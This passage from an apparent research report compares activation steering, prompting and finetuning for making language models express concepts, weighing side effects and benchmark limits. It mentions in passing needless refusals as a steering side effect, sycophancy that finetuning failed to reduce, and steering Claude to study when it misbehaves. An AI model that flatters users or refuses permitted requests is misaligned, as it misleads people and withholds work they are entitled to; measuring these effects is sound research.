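| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a prompt by adding a learned direction at every layer and adjusting its strength for each token. It outperforms the prompt because its outputs express the concept more strongly, though they are somewhat less relevant. A plain difference in means, which produced most of the trait vectors in earlier experiments, did much worse than either. Full finetuning is harder to compare because Yang and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 15 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods.

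The researchers expressed each of the eleven side effects as a loss relative to its measure's range, then averaged the losses. For A-PSR on this model, the average loss was 0.12. They also drew a million random sets of weights to test whether the model-written prompt's good result depended on weighting all the side effects equally. In 99.9% of draws, no steering setting beat the prompt on both concept expression and average loss. The figure was 92% when the weights fell mostly on a few measures.

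The prompt does less damage, but A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly, so neither is better in general. A developer who needs a concept expressed very strongly might accept the extra damage. The average can also hide a trade-off between side effects. On this model, methods that did well on most measures did not reliably avoid needless refusals.

Weak steering sometimes improved a model's other abilities. In the smaller Gemma model, some low coefficients raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An arbitrary small disturbance shouldn't behave this way, so the steered concept probably interacts with the ability. Checking only for losses at high steering strength would miss such effects.

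SteerScope's concepts, however, represent character traits poorly. They come from a list of sparse autoencoder features, and the training examples work something related to the concept into an answer. A method can therefore succeed by mentioning a topic, which is more like adopting the vegan persona than becoming conscientious. The replies were also single answers of at most 128 tokens, too short to show the repetition that built up over several turns in the honesty experiments. The judge is fairly noisy as well. In AxBench's validation, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters.

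Steering does better in comparisons on traits themselves. Bas and Novak found it slightly ahead of prompting on personality. It was also slightly ahead on PersonalityBench, where steering and finetuning scored nearly the same. Prompting did better for whole roles and for disclosing hidden mistakes, which both require particular content as well as a manner. Finetuning scored much higher than steering on multiple-choice truthfulness but failed to reduce sycophancy in Llama 2's written answers. None of the three approaches is best for every attribute, and a comparison on one attribute is weak evidence about another.

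### Research and products

All the comparisons in this section took place in research settings, almost entirely on open models. Ding and colleagues chose their requirements with deployment in mind and conclude that steering still falls short of them, but they did not test a product. Braun writes that unreliability hinders wider adoption but gives no evidence about what developers do. Anthropic steered its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the emotion experiments to study how the model works and when it misbehaves. Those experiments do not show whether Anthropic or any other company applies steering vectors to the models its customers use.
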